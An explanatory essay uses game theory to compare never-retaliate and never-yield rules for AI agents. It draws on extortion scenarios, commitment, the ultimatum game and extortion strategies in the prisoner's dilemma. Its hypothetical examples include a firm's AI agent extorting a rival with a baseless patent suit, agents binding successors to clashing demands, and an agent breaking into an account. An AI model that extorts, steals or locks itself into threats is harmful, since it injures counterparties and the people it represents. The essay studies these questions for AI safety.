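# Never Retaliating and Never Yielding to Threats: What Each Costs an AI Agent

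## What counts as a threat, and what would each rule forbid?

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal for somebody over many steps. It might negotiate a contract, buy supplies or run a firm's legal correspondence. When two agents want the same thing, one can threaten the other, and the people who build an agent can decide in advance how it will behave when that happens. They could build it never to harm anyone in response to anything, which means it never carries out a threat, or never to give in to a threat, however much harm refusing brings. The two designs fail against different opponents, though either looks like a way to stay out of fights. Most of the vocabulary for comparing them comes from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide.

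Suppose two rival firms, Arden and Boyle, sell warehouse software, and each has put an AI agent in charge of its dealings with the other. On Monday, Arden's agent tells Boyle's that Arden will file a patent suit unless Boyle hands over $1 million worth of computing time by Friday. Arden has no real case. The suit would cost it $500,000 in fees and win it nothing, but it would freeze Boyle's sales for long enough to cost Boyle $10 million. Boyle could retaliate by switching off a data feed that Arden's product depends on, which would cost Arden $2 million and Boyle $1 million. These sums are a thousand times those in Baumann's *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on how threats work, in which Alice has a button that destroys all of Bob's money.

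What Boyle's agent does next depends on its rule. Under a never-yield rule it refuses, and it would refuse even if Arden had asked for one dollar. The rule doesn't determine whether it switches off the feed afterwards. Under a never-retaliate rule it can pay or refuse, and it can defend itself in court, but it must leave the feed on whatever Arden does. If Arden's agent knows this, it also knows that suing will cost $500,000 and no more. Under a no-extortion rule Boyle's agent can pay, refuse, defend itself in court, warn Arden that a suit will end the feed, and end the feed if Arden sues. The same rule would have prevented Arden's agent from sending Monday's message.

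### Threats, offers and the baseline

A threat is a declared intention to harm someone unless they comply, where carrying it out would leave the threatener worse off. The demand is whatever the threatener wants in return for holding off. Here Arden's agent is the threatener and Boyle's agent is the target. If Arden stood to profit from suing in any case, its message would be notice of a lawsuit rather than a threat.

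Slantchev (2014) points out in *National Security Strategy*, a set of lecture notes, that a promise is a burden to its maker when it succeeds, while a threat is a burden when it fails. If Arden had offered $1 million for the computing time and Boyle had accepted, Arden would have had to pay the $1 million. With a threat, Arden only has to send an email to get the same computing time, provided that Boyle gives in.

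Threats also differ in purpose. Deterrence means preventing an act by making the other side expect to lose by it, which is what Boyle is attempting with the warning about the feed. Arden is trying to make Boyle do something, which Slantchev calls compellence. A deterrent threat can stand for years, since nothing happens until the other side acts. A compellent threat needs a deadline, or the target can stall, which is why Arden set one for Friday. Slantchev's example of failing to set a deadline is Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the United Nations during the Cuban missile crisis, who told the Soviets he would wait for an answer until hell froze over. Waiting suited the Soviets because they needed time to make their missiles operational.

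Telling a threat from an offer is harder. "Your money or your life" is a threat and "work for me and I will pay you" is an offer, yet both have the form "do this, or else you get the worse of two outcomes". The difference depends on how those outcomes compare with what would have happened had nobody made the proposal, which the philosopher Robert Nozick called the baseline. Refusing a threat leaves a person worse off than the baseline, while refusing an offer leaves them where they started.

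Baumann builds three definitions on this idea, which he calls the "default option". In trade, both sides change what they do so that each ends up better off than the default. In extortion, one side threatens to make the other worse off than the default unless it gets something, and usually gains nothing by following through. Retaliation also leaves both sides worse off, but it is triggered by the other side's harmful or uncooperative act. Arden's demand is extortion because Arden would never have filed a worthless suit for its own sake. If Arden had a strong patent case that it meant to bring, the same message would be an offer to settle. Boyle would pay $1 million to avoid a loss it already faced, and both firms would be better off than the default.

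So whether something counts as a threat can depend on Arden's intentions, which Boyle cannot see, and rivals will often disagree about what would have happened anyway. Baumann notes that even a law punishing people who fail to help in an emergency technically counts as extortion, at least of a pure egoist who would otherwise walk past.

Most people condemn extortion but accept proportionate retaliation, although both destroy value. Baumann explains this in practical terms. Extortion makes the world worse for nearly everyone, so nearly everyone has reason to condemn the practice. The possibility of retaliation helps keep people cooperative, so most people benefit from it even though each act of retaliation does damage. This explanation seems right but incomplete, and it shows why someone might want to forbid an AI agent to extort but allow it to retaliate proportionately.

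### Three rules that are easy to run together

The no-extortion rule forbids an agent from making threats to extract concessions, but it allows retaliation. The never-retaliate rule forbids carrying out harm in response to anything, whether or not the agent threatened it beforehand. The never-yield rule forbids granting what a threat demands, however bad the consequences of refusing.

| Rule | May the agent demand payment under threat? | May it pay when threatened? | May it hit back? |
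|---|---|---|---|
| No-extortion | No | Yes | Yes |
| Never-retaliate | Only as a bluff | Yes | No |
| Never-yield | Yes | No | Yes |

The entry "only as a bluff" means that the never-retaliate rule lets an agent make an extortionate threat but not carry it out. Carrying it out means harming someone because they refused, and the rule forbids harm in response to anything. Once other agents know that, they can ignore its threats, so the rule prevents both extortion and deterrence. A no-extortion agent can still deter others. It cannot open with a demand, but it can tell Arden that Arden will lose the feed if it sues, and follow through.

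The never-yield rule does not limit aggression. A firm could build an agent that relentlessly extorts others and give it this rule for protection. An agent that neither bullies others nor gives in to bullying would need two of these rules. The natural pair is no-extortion and never-yield, because it still allows retaliation.

AI safety researchers are interested in rules this narrow partly because the broader aim, an AI that reliably wants what its developers intend, may prove too hard. *Project Ideas* (2024), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that even if it proves very hard to make an AI accept human correction, it might not be as hard to keep it from being spiteful. The *Model Persona Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that works to prevent AI systems from causing suffering on a vast scale, prefers cooperative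 AIs to uncooperative ones if AIs do end up with the wrong goals.

Training a model to follow one of these rules may also affect how it follows the others. Taylor's *Measurement Research Agenda*, an earlier plan from the same group, lists as an open question under what conditions training a model to resist exploitation also makes it punitive, by which Taylor means inclined to punish wrongdoers disproportionately. If the training has that effect, a developer who trains an agent never to yield may also get one that retaliates too harshly.

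### Why a failed threat is hard to believe

Credibility is the degree to which others believe that an agent will do what it says. Arden's threat has little credibility if its agent cares only about Arden's money. If Boyle has refused by Friday, the agent can either spend $500,000 on a suit that wins Arden nothing or let the matter drop. Arden won't get the computing time either way, so the agent lets it drop. Boyle's agent can work this out on Monday, so it refuses. Arden's agent can predict that refusal, so it never makes the threat.

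Game theorists formalize this reasoning as subgame perfect equilibrium, which Reinhard Selten proposed in 1965. A plan passes this test only if every step would still be worth taking when the time came. The plan "sue if they refuse" fails the test. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, concludes that when rational agents face a threat only once, nobody carries it out, because nobody would believe it.

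The same argument applies to Boyle. Once Arden has sued, switching off the feed would cost Boyle $1 million and would not end the suit, so Boyle's warning is empty too. If Boyle's agent is purely self-interested and the encounter is a single one, the never-retaliate rule would take away no credible threat, because the agent had none. The rule is a disadvantage only where retaliation would otherwise be believable. Baumann suspects that people find it psychologically easier to commit to retaliating than to commit to an extortionate threat. If the same is true of AI agents, the defender would have an advantage.

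Threats do work in practice, and one of the two standard explanations is reputation. If Arden plans to send the same letter to a dozen other firms next year, a pointless suit against Boyle this year makes those letters believable, which can make the $500,000 worth spending. Reputation matters for the target too. Baumann points out that paying an extortionist $10,000 may cost far more than that if it attracts others.

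The other explanation is commitment, an act or design feature that makes it impossible to change course later or leaves the threatener worse off for doing so. Slantchev describes several ways a threatener can commit itself. It can automate the response, as many countries do in a mild form with trade procedures that raise tariffs automatically when another country subsidizes its exports. It can delegate the decision to somebody less tempted to back out. Cold War proposals to give the Germans direct control over NATO nuclear weapons in Europe followed this reasoning, because the Germans could commit to using them against a Soviet invasion more credibly than the Americans could. Or it can make retreat impossible, as armies once did by burning the bridges behind them.

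Slantchev gives a numerical example of the last of these. Two sides in a crisis each decide whether to escalate. If both do, each loses 5. If only one does, it gains 1 and the other loses 1. If neither does, nothing changes. When neither side can commit, each escalates a fifth of the time in the equilibrium Slantchev finds most reasonable, and each loses 0.2 on average. If one side visibly makes it impossible for itself to back down, the other loses 5 by escalating and only 1 by backing down, so it backs down and the first side gains 1.

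The danger is that if both sides burn their bridges, both lose 5 under the same figures. Software may make this easier to do by accident. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni suggests that AIs could make themselves believable by deploying subordinate agents bound to instructions that others can audit. He then imagines two AIs that each lock a successor into demanding 60% of the same resource. Neither can immediately verify what the other has done, so each finds out too late that the other has made the same demand.

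A never-yield rule is a commitment of this kind, made by the target instead of the threatener. Baumann describes a target who publicly announces that she will never give in, so that giving in would damage her reputation as well as lose her the money. It is not obvious whether this works against a committed threatener, and better prediction does not settle the question. Baumann imagines two agents that can read each other's source code. The threatener might see that the target will refuse and leave it alone, or the target might see that the threatener has bound itself to follow through, and pay. Baumann finds both outcomes about equally plausible at first sight, and it is hard to see what in the set-up would favor either.

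Anger can also make people's threats credible. In *Credible Threats*, Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2025) study a game in which the first player can share, leaving $7 for herself and $13 for the second player, or grab. If she grabs, the second player can accept $3 while she keeps $17, or punish her, in which case both get nothing. The textbook prediction is that she grabs and he accepts, since $3 is more than nothing. Their theory adds that a player who expected $13 and can now get at most $3 is frustrated by the $10 loss, and may be willing to give up the $3 to take away her $17. If he expected her to grab, he isn't frustrated and takes the money. Sending a threat beforehand can set up this frustration, because he then expects her to heed it and share. In their laboratory experiment, second players who could send messages punished more often, and the threats deterred first players from grabbing.

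AI agents may have no equivalent. Clifton observes that they lack signals such as visible anger, which evolution gave humans, though he allows that training among other agents could give them some humanlike habits in such games.

### When refusing is itself a threat

That experiment is closely related to the ultimatum game, which is among the most studied in experimental economics. A proposer suggests how to split a sum of money, say $10, and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. Suppose the proposer offers $1. Rejecting it costs the responder $1 and the proposer $9, and the responder can't gain anything later because the game is over. Subgame perfection therefore predicts that responders will accept the smallest possible offer and that proposers will offer no more than that, but people typically reject unfair splits.

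Clifton notes that turning down an offer in the ultimatum game is equivalent to carrying out a threat. A responder whose policy is "give me a decent share or we both get nothing" has made a demand and threatened a harm, and inflicting that harm means giving up the responder's own share. If the proposer makes a low offer anyway, the responder is in the same position as Arden with the suit on Friday night, because the threat has failed and carrying it out would only lose money.

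Read literally, the never-retaliate rule forbids the responder to reject $1, because rejecting imposes a $9 loss in response to something the proposer did. A proposer who knows the rule will offer a cent. The agent's exploitability, meaning how much a counterpart who knows its rule can take from it, is therefore nearly the whole sum. If the builders have also given the agent a never-yield rule, worded so that a low take-it-or-leave-it offer counts as a threat, it will break one rule by accepting and the other by rejecting.

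In DiGiovanni's (2026) *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, each agent reports what it demands and what it will do if talks fail, such as leaving the disputed resource alone or starting a conflict. His sample program demands everything from a counterpart that would provably give in. With any other counterpart, it accepts no less than half and fights if there is no agreement. A sensibly worded never-retaliate rule would forbid only the fighting, so the agent could still hold out for half and walk away if it didn't get it.

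Walking away is harmless, however, only if it leaves the other side at the baseline. It does when two players with no history are dividing $10, because both go home with what they brought. The baseline is less clear between firms that already deal with each other. Suppose that Arden drops the lawsuit and instead announces that it will pay one dollar for Boyle's data feed next year, and Boyle's agent switches the feed off. The agent might have answered the lawsuit the same way, at the same $2 million cost to Arden. Whether the agent is retaliating or just declining a very low price depends on whether Arden was entitled to expect the feed to continue. Builders who want their agent to be able to refuse a bad price but not to retaliate have to write a baseline into the rule. If they leave it out and Arden learns this, Boyle's agent must keep supplying the feed at whatever price Arden names.

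## When does it pay to threaten an agent that never yields or never retaliates?

If the builders have worded each rule sensibly, so that both sides agree on what counts as a threat and what counts as retaliation, then whether it pays to threaten the agent depends on a few sums of money and some guesses about how the agent will respond. This is easiest to work out in Baumann's example of Alice and Bob, because the two have no other dealings that could complicate the baseline. The fractions below also apply to Arden and Boyle, since their sums are in the same proportions.

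Alice and Bob each own $10,000. Alice has a button that destroys all of Bob's money and costs her $500 to press, and she says she will press it unless he sends her $1,000. Baumann gives the outcomes in a companion essay, *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*. If Bob pays, Alice ends up with $11,000 and Bob with $9,000. If nothing happens, both keep $10,000. If Bob refuses and Alice presses the button, she has $9,500 and he has nothing.

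*Factors of extortion scenarios* adds a second button, for Bob, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own. Baumann calls this a counterthreat. If Bob is certain to press his button whenever Alice presses hers, the situation is equivalent to one where only Alice has a button, and pressing it costs her $2,500 and him $11,000. Baumann lets Bob go into debt. These figures are Baumann's, but the probabilities calculated from them below and the later example of a thief are not.

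### How likely must Bob be to pay?

We assume that Alice has committed to pressing the button if Bob refuses. Without that commitment, a rational Bob ignores her. Schwarz and Sonin (2004), in *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments*, cite a finding by Shavell and Spier that a blackmailer who would lose by carrying out the threat cannot extract a payment, even if the two sides deal with each other forever.

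If Bob pays, Alice gains the demand. If he refuses, she loses the cost of pressing the button plus whatever retaliation she expects. Write g for the demand, c for the cost of pressing, r for the expected retaliation and p for the chance that Bob pays. On average the threat earns her

p × g − (1 − p) × (c + r)

which is more than zero when

p > (c + r) / (g + c + r)

If Bob has no button, or has one he will never use, r is zero and the threshold is 500/1,500, or 1/3. If he is certain to retaliate, r is $2,000 and the threshold is 2,500/3,500, or 5/7. A never-retaliate rule therefore makes Bob worth threatening for anyone who thinks the chance he will pay is greater than 1/3.

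If Alice knows that Bob never yields, p is zero. Threatening him then loses her $500 if he doesn't retaliate and $2,500 if he does, so she does better to leave him alone. Bob therefore doesn't need to retaliate to deter an extortionist who makes this calculation.

A Bob who always pays gets no such protection from his counterthreat. Alice collects her $1,000 however much harm he could do her, because she never has to press her button and so he never presses his. Retaliation deters her only when she has some doubt that he will pay. If she thinks he is as likely to refuse as to pay, then on average she gains $250 by threatening a Bob who does not retaliate and loses $750 by threatening one who does.

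Baumann mentions a harsher policy of punishing the threat itself, whether or not Alice carries it out. If Bob hands over the $1,000 and then presses his button, Alice is $1,000 worse off for having threatened him. Bob is $2,000 worse off, so the policy makes sense only if it prevents later threats.

Alice's decision depends on the retaliation she expects. If she thinks there is only a one in four chance that Bob would use his button, r is $500 and her threshold is 1/2. The retaliation can also come from someone other than Bob. Baumann treats laws against extortion, and coalitions that punish extortionists, as ways of raising the threatener's losses, so an agent that never retaliates still has some protection if Alice fears the police.

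### Threats that might not go off

Thomas Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, called it a paradox of deterrence that the harm a threatener would suffer by carrying out a threat need not make a critical difference, provided the other side believes the threat. In Alice's case, this corresponds to p being 1, when her costs drop out. Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2019), in *We haven't got but one more day*, a study of the Cuban missile crisis, reply that this holds only if the threatener is certain that everything will go to plan. If the other side might refuse, or the threat might go off by accident, the threatener should use the smallest threat that will work. Somebody who has only one very large threat can shrink it by making refusal risk disaster rather than guarantee it.

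Suppose that Alice wires her button to a device that presses it one time in five if Bob refuses. Refusing now costs Bob $2,000 on average, which is still twice the demand. His refusal costs Alice $100 on average, or $500 if Bob is certain to hit back when the button goes off. Her thresholds fall from 1/3 to 1/11 without retaliation, and from 5/7 to 1/3 with it. Bob is therefore no better protected with a counterthreat than he was without one against the full threat. Schwarz and Sonin show that an aggressor who can make threats of this kind may be able to take everything the victim would gain by avoiding the conflict, even without the power to commit.

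If Bob never yields, the weaker threat is still unprofitable for Alice, but only barely. If she thinks there is even a one in ten chance that he will pay, she expects a net gain of $10. The less a threat costs her, the more certain she must be that he never yields to be deterred.

### When should Bob refuse?

Once Alice has made her threat, Bob must choose between a certain loss of $1,000 and some chance of losing $10,000. If he has no counterthreat, refusing is better only if the chance that she will press the button is below 1 in 10. In general, the threshold is the demand divided by the harm. A counterthreat that he is bound to use makes refusing slightly less attractive, because it raises the harm to $11,000 and lowers the threshold to 1 in 11. These figures treat every dollar as equally valuable to Bob. If losing everything would be more than ten times as bad for him as losing $1,000,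 which seems likely for most people, he should pay even when she is somewhat less likely to press the button.

If Alice is fully committed to her threat, the chance that she carries it out is 1, so Bob should pay. If Bob is fully committed to refusing, Alice should not threaten him. In his agenda for the Effective Altruism Foundation, Clifton identifies both results as equilibria, meaning that neither side could do better by changing course alone. If each side expects the other to back down, Alice threatens and Bob refuses, which is the worst result for both.

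That analysis covers a single encounter, but Bob's builders are choosing a rule for many encounters, so they also have to count the threats that the rule deters. Suppose that a Bob who always pays would receive 20 demands over the years, earning the money back in between, at a total cost of $20,000. A Bob who always refuses might receive two threats, one of which is carried out, at a cost of $10,000. Refusing is the better policy if it leads to fewer than one executed threat for every ten demands that yielding would have attracted.

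In this example, refusing is the better policy, but it looks like a mistake each time Bob is threatened. On both occasions there is an even chance that the threatener will follow through, so refusing replaces a sure loss of $1,000 with an average loss of $5,000. An agent that decides afresh each time may well pay, which is the main reason to build in the refusal beforehand. Baumann notes that this depends on the agent's decision theory, its method of working out which choice is best. An agent that considers only what its present choice will cause gives in to a credible threat. An agent that also considers how much the threatener's decision depended on predicting its choice may refuse without needing a rule.

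Alice can also choose how much to ask for. A larger demand is worth making at a lower chance of success, but it gives Bob more reason to refuse. If Bob cannot retaliate, a demand for $9,000 is worth making if he pays more than one time in 19, but he does better to refuse unless he is at least 90% sure that she will press the button. If she asks for $10, he should pay even if the chance that she will press it is only one in a thousand, but she has to be 98% sure that he will pay. Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* describes the same tradeoff for states, which run a greater risk of war when they demand larger concessions.

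Baumann's guide to when extortion works has three conditions. The threatener should stand to gain more than she could lose, the target should lose more than twice as much by refusing as by paying, and the threat should hurt the target more than the threatener. The third condition seems redundant. If Alice demands more than she could lose, and Bob would lose more than twice her demand by refusing, then he would lose more than twice what she would. Baumann illustrates the third condition with a button that would destroy all of Alice's money as well as Bob's. That threat is implausible, but it already fails the first condition, because Alice would be risking $10,000 to gain $1,000.

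### An aggressor who does not ask

Alice's threat works only if Bob sends her the money. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, Schelling distinguishes taking what you want from making someone give it to you. Taking depends on how strong the other side is, while coercion depends on what the other side wants and fears. For example, a tank or a bulldozer can force its way down a road whatever the other drivers want, but anyone else has to threaten a collision and hope the other driver cares about his car. That threat won't work against an unmanned vehicle. An agent that never yields is much like the unmanned vehicle. Nobody gains by threatening it, but someone strong enough can still take what they want by force.

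Now replace Alice with a thief who makes no demand and takes $1,000 of Bob's money at a cost of $500. These figures are not Baumann's, but they match Alice's demand and the cost of her button. The thief does not need Bob to agree, so the chance that he pays drops out, and theft is profitable whenever

g > c + r

If Bob doesn't retaliate, the thief nets $500 from each theft. A never-yield rule doesn't prevent this, because the thief doesn't demand anything from him. In the software case, Boyle's agent could refuse all of Arden's demands and still lose the computing time if Arden's agent breaks into the account.

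Expected retaliation of more than $500 stops the thief. Bob's button would cost the thief $2,000, so a more than one in four chance that Bob will press it is enough. A lock that raises the cost of the theft above $1,000 works just as well, and a never-retaliate rule allows it because it harms nobody. Baumann also suggests holding wealth in forms that are useless to other people, such as a PhD instead of money.

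An extortionist pays her costs only when the threat fails, whereas a thief pays them every time. If Alice can do either, she will extort from a Bob who always pays, which earns her $1,000, and steal from a Bob who never pays and never hits back, which earns her $500. Bob loses $1,000 in both cases. A counterthreat doesn't help the Bob who always pays, because Alice can extort from him instead of stealing. To be safe from this Alice, Bob has to refuse her demands and be able to punish or block theft.

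### Four kinds of Bob

The table adds one more aggressor, the undeterred threatener, who threatens Bob and carries out the threat even though Bob was never going to pay, perhaps to frighten the next target. The extortionist and the thief both know Bob's rule and act only if they expect to profit. A Bob who retaliates presses his button after Alice presses hers or after a theft, but not after paying a demand.

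| Bob's rule | Calculating extortionist | Thief | Undeterred threatener |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yields, does not retaliate | Threatens; Bob loses $1,000 | Steals; Bob loses $1,000 | Threatens; Bob loses $1,000 |
| Yields, retaliates | Threatens; Bob loses $1,000 | Stays away | Threatens; Bob loses $1,000 |
| Never yields, does not retaliate | Stays away | Steals; Bob loses $1,000 | Presses the button; Bob loses $10,000 |
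| Never yields, retaliates | Stays away | Stays away | Presses the button; Bob loses $11,000 and the threatener $2,500 |

No row is best in every column, so the choice depends on whom Bob expects to meet. If he never retaliates, refusing is better than paying when fewer than 1 in 10 of the threateners he would meet are undeterred and the rest are calculating extortionists, the same threshold as before.

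For a Bob who never yields, the ability to retaliate saves $1,000 for each thief it keeps away and costs $1,000 for each undeterred threatener, because he presses his own button after he has lost everything. He should want it if he expects to meet more thieves than undeterred threateners. For a Bob who yields, the table understates the cost of retaliating. It shows no cost because the only aggressors who would provoke him to retaliate stay away, but some thieves will steal whatever Bob does, and each of them would cost a retaliating Bob $2,000 instead of $1,000.

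### What the numbers take for granted

The table assumes that aggressors know Bob's rule. If Alice cannot tell agents apart, she will use the share of agents that pay as her estimate of p. If 40% of them pay and none retaliates, it is worth threatening all of them, including a never-yielding Bob. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, face the same problem with AI agents based on language models. In their example, Alice threatens to spend $100 on negative advertisements about Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. They test a way of redirecting such threats towards something harmless, which works only if Alice believes that Bob's agent has the goals he gave it. They also acknowledge that she might ignore those goals out of incompetence.

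It also assumes that both sides know the payoffs and can judge the odds. Daniel Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a lecture first given in 1959, analyzed a similar game in which the victim resists or complies and the threatener punishes or doesn't. He concluded that successful blackmail is an art and not a matter of logic, because payoff estimates are subjective. In 1962, he was a junior member of a working group during the Cuban missile crisis. Dixit and colleagues report that he and his immediate superiors put the chance of war between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, while President Kennedy put it at 1 in 5 on the day the blockade began. Bob's threshold of 1 in 10 falls between those estimates, so two well-informed advisers could easily give him opposite advice.

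Finally, Bob's agent has to recognize threats, and like Boyle's agent, it may be unable to tell whether the other side would gain by carrying one out. A rival might run negative advertisements at a loss out of spite, or as ordinary, profitable competition.

"Send me $900 or I will take $1,000" sounds like extortion, but a thief who says it would profit by going ahead with the theft, so it is not a threat under the definition used so far. If Bob can't stop the theft, paying saves him $100. It also earns the thief $900 instead of $500, which gives the thief a reason to come back. An extortionist who knows that Bob's agent treats thieves differently can pretend to be one.

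One method that Oesterheld and colleagues test uses a separate prompt to decide whether a message contains the relevant kind of threat before the model decides how to respond. A never-yield agent would need something similar. If its detector misses a threat, the agent may pay Alice as though she were a supplier. If the detector mistakes an ordinary hard bargain for a threat, the agent will turn down a deal that Bob wanted.

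## What does never retaliating cost against an aggressive counterpart?

An agent that never retaliates can lose money even if nobody attacks it, because other agents may offer it worse terms. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, by Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, raises this as a possible drawback of a proposal from the Center on Long-Term Risk that developers reduce spite in AI systems. Spite here means a desire to frustrate others for its own sake, including a taste for revenge. A spiteful AI minds the damage of a conflict less, so it is more likely to fight when it could have settled. But a rival that expects a fight has a reason to offer good terms. If rivals notice that developers have made an AI less spiteful, they may offer it less.

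An agent with no desire for revenge can still punish when punishing serves a purpose, and Macé and colleagues want AIs to keep that ability. A never-retaliate rule removes it, so the worry about worse terms applies more strongly to an agent that follows the rule than to one that merely lacks spite.

The share-or-grab game, in which the second player stands to get $13 or $3, gives a rough idea of the loss. Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2019) report in *Threats*, an early draft of their work on credible threats, that first players shared 35% of the time when the second player had to stay silent and 63% when the second player could send a message beforehand. Across all the payoffs they tested, first players shared after 66% of threats to punish and 46% of other messages. Second players carried out 43% of the threats that first players defied. Based on these rates, being able to send a message raised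 the second player's average earnings in the $13 game from just under $6 to about $9. A second player who never punishes, and whose opponent knows it, can expect $3.

Macé and colleagues still think the effect on real AIs would be small, because other agents may know too little about what shapes an AI's preferences to react when developers change them, or may already have committed to a course of action that the AI's temperament won't affect.

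The first reason holds for small changes in temperament. If Alice thinks there is a 50% chance that Bob would press his button in return, threatening him is worthwhile if she thinks he is more than 60% likely to give in. If she hears that he has mellowed and lowers her estimate to 40%, that threshold falls only to about 57%. But if Bob publishes a never-retaliate rule and she believes it, the threshold falls to 33%. Rules are also easier to discover than temperaments. If Boyle bought its agent from a vendor, Arden can buy the same one and provoke it in private to see whether it retaliates.

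The never-retaliate rule saves Bob money against an aggressor committed to attacking whatever he does. However, aggressors choose their commitments with some idea of whom they will meet. A firm that would not build a thieving agent when one target in twenty is defenseless might well build one when most are. The reply from Macé and colleagues is therefore convincing for one developer making a modest change, but much less so for a rule that many developers adopt openly.

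### Cooperating with everyone

Most of what theorists know about retaliation over a long relationship comes from the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. With the usual payoffs, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0. In a single round, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. Over many rounds, a player's choice can also depend on how the other has behaved.

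If Bob cooperates in every round whatever Alice does, her best reply is to defect every time, and after 100 rounds she has 500 points and he has none. If Bob instead plays tit for tat, he cooperates in the first round and then copies Alice's previous move. If she always defects, he gets nothing in the first round and they get 1 point each in every later round, so she finishes with 104 points and he with 99. If she always cooperates, both finish with 300. Alice now does better by cooperating, even though Bob never threatened her.

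Shulman (2012), in *Zero-Determinant Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, points out that tit for tat never outscores its opponent in a match. It did well in political scientist Robert Axelrod's 1980s computer tournaments because it had many high-scoring games with other cooperative programs.

As with Boyle's data feed, whether a never-retaliate agent may play tit for tat depends on the baseline in its rule. If cooperating means delivering goods and Alice stops, a sensibly worded rule lets Bob stop too, because that leaves her no worse off than if they had never traded. So the loss of 500 points to nothing comes mainly from a badly worded rule. But withholding goods does nothing against a thief who never traded with Bob.

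### How to extort inside the game

A partner who can stop cooperating at any time can also be exploited. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed how Alice can guarantee herself a fixed multiple of Bob's gain. A player's gain is their average score per round above 1 point, which is what both players get if they never cooperate. Press and Dyson call the multiple the extortion factor. One strategy with a factor of 3 is the following.

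| What happened in the last round | Chance that Alice cooperates now |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Only Alice cooperated | 1/2 |
| Only Bob cooperated | 7/26 |
| Neither cooperated | 0 |

To see why this works, let x be the share of rounds in which both cooperate, y the share in which only Alice does and z the share in which only Bob does. Over a long game, Alice has to switch from cooperating to defecting as often as she switches back, give or take one. She switches to defecting after 2/13 of the x rounds and half of the y rounds, and she switches back after 7/26 of the z rounds. So

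(2/13)x + (1/2)y = (7/26)z, or 4x + 13y = 7z

Alice's average gain above 1 point is 2x − y + 4z, and Bob's is 2x + 4y − z. Setting the first equal to three times the second gives 4x + 13y = 7z again, so her gain is always three times his, however Bob plays. Press and Dyson also prove that remembering more of the past than Alice does would not help him.

If Bob always defects, both get 1 point a round. If he always cooperates, Alice cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11, which gives her about 3.73 points a round and him about 1.91. That is the best he can do against this strategy, so anyone who simply adjusts his play to raise his own score will end up always cooperating. Alice can't raise the factor without limit, because although her score would approach 4.33, Bob's would approach 1 and he would have no reason to cooperate.

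If Bob understands what Alice is doing, he can refuse to cooperate until she offers something fairer, which makes the game an ultimatum game. While he refuses, he loses 0.91 points a round and she loses 2.73. If she gives in and they both cooperate from then on, he gets 1.09 more a round than by submitting, so five rounds of fair play make up for six rounds of refusal. If she never gives in, he loses for as long as he refuses. Press and Dyson describe this as Alice having gone to lunch and left her strategy running. A never-retaliate rule with a sensible baseline lets Bob refuse, because Alice still gets the 1 point she could have had without him.

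### Do extortioners prosper?

Extortioners do well against individual opponents but badly in large populations. In Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund's *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012), players in a simulated population tend to copy whoever is scoring well. Successful extortioners therefore meet other extortioners more often, and each then gets only the 1 point for mutual defection. With the parameters in these simulations, extortion is a good strategy only in populations of about ten or fewer.

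Unconditional cooperators are the exception, because extortioners can coexist with them indefinitely. Hilbe and colleagues' formula for the balance implies that a third of the population will be extortioners if cooperating gives the partner three times what the cooperator gives up and the extortion factor is 3. Tit-for-tat players and several other types can break up this arrangement. The cooperators' situation supports the fear about never-retaliate rules without a baseline, since the extortioners depend on exploiting them.

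Extortion can also last if the two sides belong to separate populations, so that extortioners never meet each other, and one side adapts more slowly. In a simulation of host animals and the microbes living in them, the slower-adapting hosts profited from not responding and ended up with more than 90% of the gains. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (Adami and Hintze, 2012) adds that strategies like Press and Dyson's can be stable if the players using them recognize each other. That may be a realistic worry about AI agents, since copies of one commercial product could probably identify each other.

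The most successful strategies in large populations retaliate, but mildly. Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, call them generous. A generous player always returns cooperation, sometimes forgives defection, and loses more than the partner does whenever the two fall short of full cooperation. In one simulation, the population spent over 100 times longer near the most robust of these strategies than it would have by chance. But in a large population, generosity is safe only if a partner who undermines full cooperation loses at least about half as much as the generous player does. Unconditional cooperation falls far short of that, because the partner gains by defecting.

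People seem to retaliate against extortion without being taught to. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014), 60 biology students each played 60 rounds against one of four computer programs, without being told that their opponent was a program. Two programs were extortionate, one of them with an extortion factor of 3, and two were generous. A student would have earned the most against any of the four by cooperating in every round.

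The students cooperated in 34% of rounds against the extortionate programs and 68% against the generous ones. By the last ten rounds, a third of those facing extortion refused to cooperate at all, compared with one in 30 of those facing generosity. The extortionate programs earned more than their opponents, but the strongly extortionate one averaged only 19.2 cents a round, while its generous counterpart made 23.7. Against strong extortion, each cent that a student gave up by cooperating less cost the program about 2.6 cents. Cooperating less earned the students no money because the programs could not change. It would have done so only against an opponent who could learn from it.

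Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, thought the students in the earlier experiment might have needed more time, or might have behaved differently had they known they were facing a machine. They ran a similar experiment with 256 students, varying the length of the game and whether the students knew about the machine. When the game lasted 500 rounds and the students knew, the extortionate program averaged 2.94 points a round and the generous one 2.26. In the other three conditions extortion did no better than generosity, and where the students did not know, it did worse. People may see little point in punishing a program to change its behavior, in which case an openly automated aggressor can get away with more than a person could.

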